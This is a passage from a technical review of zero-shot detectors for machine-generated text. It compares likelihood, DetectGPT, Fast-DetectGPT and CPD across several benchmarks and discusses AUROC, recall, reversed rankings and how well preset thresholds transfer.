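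Part of the change comes from likelihood improving. With the same scoring model, likelihood averaged 0.75 on text from GPT-3, which had no chatbot training, and 0.94 on text from ChatGPT, while DetectGPT rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. Bao and colleagues suggest that instruction training and human feedback push a model towards high-probability tokens, which would help likelihood directly. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 also favours these tokens, and likelihood had already overtaken DetectGPT at that temperature in the white-box tests. Neither explanation accounts for DetectGPT doing worse on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.

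Fast-DetectGPT had the best average, 0.91, slightly ahead of the commercial detector GPTZero. It caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a 1% false-positive rate, but catching 89% of GPT-4's stories required a false-positive rate of nearly 10%.

### MGTBench

The benchmark by He and colleagues contains essays, stories and Reuters news articles written by people and by six chatbots or instruction-following models. The researchers scored the texts with GPT-2 medium. For each method, they fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 80% of the texts and used it to classify the rest.

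They report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. F1 depends on the fitted rule's cut-off, so these figures aren't comparable with AUROCs. If half the texts are machine-written, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.67. Each cell gives likelihood's F1 first and DetectGPT's second.

| Source model | Essays | Stories | News |
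|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.968 / 0.227 | 0.841 / 0.608 | 0.926 / 0.270 |
| Claude | 0.834 / 0.236 | 0.773 / 0.517 | 0.798 / 0.558 |
| ChatGLM | 0.970 / 0.891 | 0.980 / 0.812 | 0.972 / 0.866 |
| GPT4All | 0.923 / 0.908 | 0.934 / 0.808 | 0.697 / 0.821 |
| Dolly | 0.866 / 0.844 | 0.794 / 0.719 | 0.381 / 0.782 |
| StableLM | 0.665 / 0.704 | 0.786 / 0.695 | 0.659 / 0.756 |

Likelihood did better than DetectGPT in 14 of the 18 combinations. The widest gap, on ChatGPT's essays, isn't typical of the benchmark. On Dolly's news articles, DetectGPT led by 0.40.

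An F1 of 0.227 means that DetectGPT's rule flagged very few of ChatGPT's essays. If at least half of the essays it flagged were ChatGPT's, it caught only 13% to 15% of them. This poor result reflects the score and the cut-off together, so it doesn't show how well the score alone ranked the essays.

He and colleagues suspect that rewriting changes the score less in longer texts. This fits the unusually short machine texts in three of DetectGPT's four wins (Dolly's news articles and StableLM's essays and news articles). T5 also has more gaps to fill in a long essay, which Mitchell and colleagues had already identified as a possible problem.

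Another possible cause is the number of rewrites. DetectGPT took 2,185 seconds on the essays, about 35 times as long as the 63 seconds likelihood took. Scoring 100 rewrites one at a time should take at least 100 times as long as scoring the originals, so the benchmark probably used fewer rewrites or scored them in batches.

### DetectRL

In *DetectRL*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) collected paper abstracts, BBC news articles, stories and Yelp reviews, and had GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2 70B write their own versions. They then altered copies of the machine texts, for example by paraphrasing them, adding spelling errors or mixing in human sentences.

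Averaged over the four kinds of writing, the AUROC was 0.64 for likelihood, 0.59 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.34 for DetectGPT. These averages combine altered and unaltered texts. Separating them gives a different picture:

| Machine text | Likelihood | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 0.893 | 0.528 | 0.796 |
| Reworded by a paraphrasing model | 0.913 | 0.459 | 0.751 |
| Polished by a language model | 0.786 | 0.478 | 0.617 |
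| Translated into Chinese and back | 0.220 | 0.038 | 0.178 |

Back-translation reversed the ranking for all three methods. DetectGPT's score of 0.038 means the human text had the larger discrepancy in 96% of pairs. Spelling errors and word substitutions in the machine texts lowered likelihood's score to 0.36 and DetectGPT's to 0.18. When Wu and colleagues put such errors into the human texts instead, likelihood's score rose to 0.995 and DetectGPT's to 0.88. Both methods' scores therefore depend heavily on which text contains more awkward or faulty language.

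In this benchmark, DetectGPT's rewrites came from T5-small, which is about a fiftieth the size of T5-3B and had done poorly in earlier tests. Its score of 0.528 on unaltered text is therefore weak evidence against the published configuration.

That explanation doesn't apply to Fast-DetectGPT, which doesn't use T5 and ran with its usual pair of models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo. Much of its poor performance came from one source model, Claude. In the comparison by source, which includes altered texts, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.30 on Claude's text, while likelihood scored 0.43. On the other three models, both methods averaged almost exactly 0.695.

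The scoring models may matter too. Binoculars, a detector by Hans and colleagues, had the best zero-shot result on unaltered text, 0.949. It divides a passage's log-perplexity by the cross-entropy between two models, so it corrects for predictability much as Fast-DetectGPT does. When Tang and colleagues later ran both methods with the same two Falcon models, their AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 on three benchmarks. If Binoculars used its standard Falcon pair in DetectRL, the most likely reason for Fast-DetectGPT's much lower score is that it used the older GPT-J and GPT-Neo.

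Trained classifiers did far better on this benchmark, with AUROCs above 0.98 on unaltered text, but their training data contained the same kinds of text. A RoBERTa classifier trained only on the news articles had an F1 of 0.9985 on news but 0.68 on abstracts.

### A higher AUROC with almost no recall

Fu, Guo and Li (2025) tested DetectGPT more fairly with a benchmark in *DetectAnyLLM*. They used 17 source models, 13 of them proprietary, to continue, polish or rewrite human texts of 100 to 200 words. Their prompts also asked for one of 16 writing styles, chosen at random. They removed line breaks from every text so that detectors couldn't rely on formatting. GPT-Neo 2.7B scored the texts, and T5-3B produced the perturbed versions.

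Each cell gives the AUROC, then recall at a 5% false-positive rate. These figures come from the version of the benchmark in which each model worked on different human texts.

| Task | Likelihood | Entropy | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.494, 1.5% | 0.652, 11.0% | 0.640, 2.8% | 0.777, 43.1% |
| Polish | 0.465, 2.1% | 0.554, 9.5% | 0.547, 3.6% | 0.572, 11.9% |
| Rewrite | 0.434, 1.5% | 0.581, 11.9% | 0.506, 2.8% | 0.546, 10.3% |

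DetectGPT had a higher AUROC than likelihood in all three tasks, and again in all three when the models shared the same human texts. But it caught only 1.9% to 3.6% of the machine texts across the six tests, fewer than the 5% that a detector would catch by flagging 5% of texts at random. Its highest scores therefore went to human texts more often than to machine texts, even where its overall ranking was better than chance. An AUROC of 0.64 with this pattern of scores would not help a user who wants to avoid false accusations.

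DetectGPT outperformed likelihood, but entropy outperformed DetectGPT on both measures in all six tests. Entropy also takes less computation, because it needs only one run of the scoring model and no rewrites.

Fu and colleagues also tested an older set of texts that GPT-4o had polished. DetectGPT again scored higher than likelihood on news (0.62 against 0.44), stories (0.88 against 0.81) and biomedical answers (0.56 against 0.46). On the stories it even beat Fast-DetectGPT, which scored 0.83.

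Fu and colleagues propose a detector that keeps Fast-DetectGPT's formula but retrains the scoring model. The training pushes the score towards 0 for human texts and towards 100 for machine texts, without requiring the model to remain good at predicting language. The retrained detector reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95 and recall of 76% to 78% at the same false-positive rate. However, it is no longer zero-shot, and the results come from a benchmark that Fu and colleagues built themselves.

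### Context Perturbation Discrepancy on three benchmarks

Tang and colleagues' method, CPD, compares a token's probability given the full context with its probability given a shortened context. In November 2026, they tested it on benchmarks built by other groups. GEN (2026) has text from eight open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS. DetectRL-X (2026) has text from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. HART (2025) covers six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

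The comparison doesn't include DetectGPT. Likelihood and CPD used Falcon-7B, while Fast-DetectGPT and Lastde++ used both Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Each cell again gives the AUROC and the recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Method | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.430, 9% | 0.555, 9% | 0.758, 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.470, 27% | 0.694, 16% | 0.908, 84% |
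| Lastde++ | 0.685, 43% | 0.684, 12% | 0.935, 86% |
| CPD | 0.942, 80% | 0.919, 66% | 0.983, 93% |

CPD averaged 0.948, compared with 0.779 for the best competing method, a temperature-sensitivity score called NTS. CPD's advantage is modest on HART, where Fast-DetectGPT works well. On GEN, likelihood and Fast-DetectGPT both rank human texts above machine texts slightly more than half the time.

CPD improves on Fast-DetectGPT by subtracting a short-context part from Fast-DetectGPT's full-context difference. Taken separately, with simple averaging over tokens, the full-context part scored 0.42 on GEN and the short-context part scored 0.93. On DetectRL-X, each part scored 0.72 alone, and the two together scored 0.92. Machine texts in these benchmarks tend to contain tokens that are less predictable from the previous token alone than Falcon's predictions imply, and Fast-DetectGPT cannot measure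 this.

Tang and colleagues chose the one-token window on a development set from GEN, which may slightly favour CPD on that benchmark but can't explain CPD's lead on the other two. CPD's accuracy depends on how a text is changed after it is generated. On DetectRL-X, recall was 99.9% for machine texts that a model had expanded and 45% for those it had polished. Deleting characters cut recall to 21%. On HART's machine drafts that people had rewritten by hand, CPD caught 69%, fewer than the 80% Fast-DetectGPT caught.

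### Reversed rankings

GEN's average hides much larger failures. On text from GPT-OSS-20B, likelihood's AUROC was 0.028, so a random human text looked more machine-like than a random machine text in 97% of pairs. On text from GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model in the same family, the AUROC was 0.783. Likelihood carries a strong signal in both cases, but in opposite directions, so the two figures average 0.41, which looks only slightly worse than guessing.

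The same split appears in the rest of GEN, where five of the seven baseline methods scored below 0.5 on the same five source models and above 0.5 on the other three.

Likelihood and Fast-DetectGPT both rely on machine text tending to use tokens to which the scoring model assigns high probability. Under either formula, a new model's text can still score lower than human text. It is unclear why this happens with GPT-OSS-20B but not with GPT-OSS-120B. Because the two models share a developer and family, it is hard to predict from a model's name whether its text will score above or below human text.

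Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on GPT-OSS-20B to 0.97 but lower it on GPT-OSS-120B to 0.22, so a user would need to know the source model to choose the right direction.

Longer passages don't solve the problem either. On the same GEN texts, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.61 with the first 64 tokens to 0.54 with the first 256, while on HART it rose from 0.88 to 0.96. Extra tokens make the average score more reliable, which helps only if machine texts have the higher average.

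CPD was much more consistent, scoring 0.78 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.96 on GPT-OSS-120B. But its recall on GPT-OSS-20B was only 37%, compared with 60% for NTS.

### What happens to a preset threshold

Likelihood's AUROC of 0.028 on GPT-OSS-20B reflects a reversed ranking, so no threshold can catch many machine texts without also flagging most human texts. If a detector catches a share r of machine texts at a false-positive rate f, its AUROC must be at least r × (1 − f), because recall can't fall as the threshold loosens. At an AUROC of 0.028, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts can therefore catch at most 3% of machine texts, and one that catches half of the machine texts must flag at least 94% of human texts.

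A threshold chosen on text for which a detector's ranking is reversed can make the detector fail on text from other sources. Wu and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised recall minus the false-positive rate. Fast-DetectGPT's ranking was reversed on Claude's text, and with the threshold chosen on that text, its F1 was at most 0.012 on text from any of the four models. When the ranking is reversed, the threshold that maximises this difference flags either almost everything or almost nothing, and here it flagged almost nothing.

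False positives are a separate problem because they depend only on human texts. Tang and colleagues set each detector's threshold on GEN's development texts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate, then applied it unchanged to all three test sets. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then recall.

| Method | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 5.4%, 10% | 3.9%, 7% | 6.0%, 23% |
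| Fast-DetectGPT | 3.9%, 25% | 24.9%, 49% | 3.7%, 83% |
| Binoculars | 3.8%, 23% | 30.2%, 57% | 6.6%, 86% |
| CPD | 3.8%, 78% | 7.0%, 70% | 3.5%, 92% |

Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged a quarter of the human-written texts in DetectRL-X. If a tenth of the texts being checked were machine-written, 82% of the texts it flagged would be human-written, compared with about 47% of those flagged by CPD.

Likelihood's false-positive rate stayed close to the target, but it caught very little AI-written text. Its thresholds don't always transfer this well. He et al. fitted a likelihood threshold to human and ChatGPT news articles, then applied it to essays and stories. The F1 was 0.94 on essays but 0.34 on stories, because human-written stories and news articles have different typical likelihoods. A threshold fitted to stories gave an F1 of 0.91 on essays and 0.78 on news.

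A threshold is also specific to one scoring model. When Tang and colleagues replaced Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version, CPD's average score for human texts rose from 0.06 to 1.49, much closer to the threshold of 2.06 they had chosen for the original model. The average for machine texts barely moved. Language has a smaller but still important effect. The same threshold wrongly flagged 11.8% of human texts in Spanish. Users therefore have to set the threshold using the exact scoring model and human writing similar to the texts being checked, and reset it when either changes.

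### Weak settings or a weak method?

These benchmark results could mean that perturbation detects AI text no better than likelihood alone, or that DetectGPT was run badly. Four of the comparisons used GPT-Neo 2.7B as the scoring model, so they differ mainly in the texts and the mask-filling model.

| Text | Mask-filling model | Likelihood | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 (Bao and colleagues) | T5-11B | 0.88 | 0.72 |
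| DetectRL, unaltered (Wu and colleagues) | T5-small | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Continued texts from 17 models (Fu and colleagues) | T5-3B | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Texts polished by GPT-4o (Fu and colleagues) | T5-3B | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Weak settings probably explain much of DetectGPT's deficit in DetectRL, and they may have contributed in MGTBench. They can't explain the result on ChatGPT and GPT-4, where DetectGPT used the strongest mask-filling model in any of these tests. The scoring model might explain part of that result, but when Mireshghallah and colleagues tested a much smaller one, it only narrowed likelihood's lead on GPT-4's text.

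Perturbation can improve on likelihood alone. With T5-3B, DetectGPT beat likelihood in all nine comparisons by Fu and colleagues, but in eight of them likelihood scored below 0.5, which is easy to beat. In the ninth, on GPT-4o's polished stories, DetectGPT improved on a likelihood score that was already useful. On the newer benchmark, DetectGPT's recall at a 5% false-positive rate was worse than random flagging.

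The evidence for Fast-DetectGPT's correction is stronger. Fast-DetectGPT had a higher AUROC than likelihood on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, in all six tests on the 2025 benchmark, and on GEN, DetectRL-X and HART. The main exceptions are DetectRL's unaltered texts and the tests by Jiang and colleagues with Qwen3 as the scoring model. But its AUROC can still be poor even when it is higher than likelihood's. On GEN, the single-model version stayed below 0.5 with all five scoring models that Tang and colleagues tried, from 0.21 with the instruction-tuned Falcon to 0.46 with Llama 3.1 8B.

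A direct test of DetectGPT on these newer texts would use T5-3B, 100 rewrites and several scoring models, including a very small one. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B would be good sources of test text, because a method that ranked text from both models correctly would be detecting something that likelihood does not capture.
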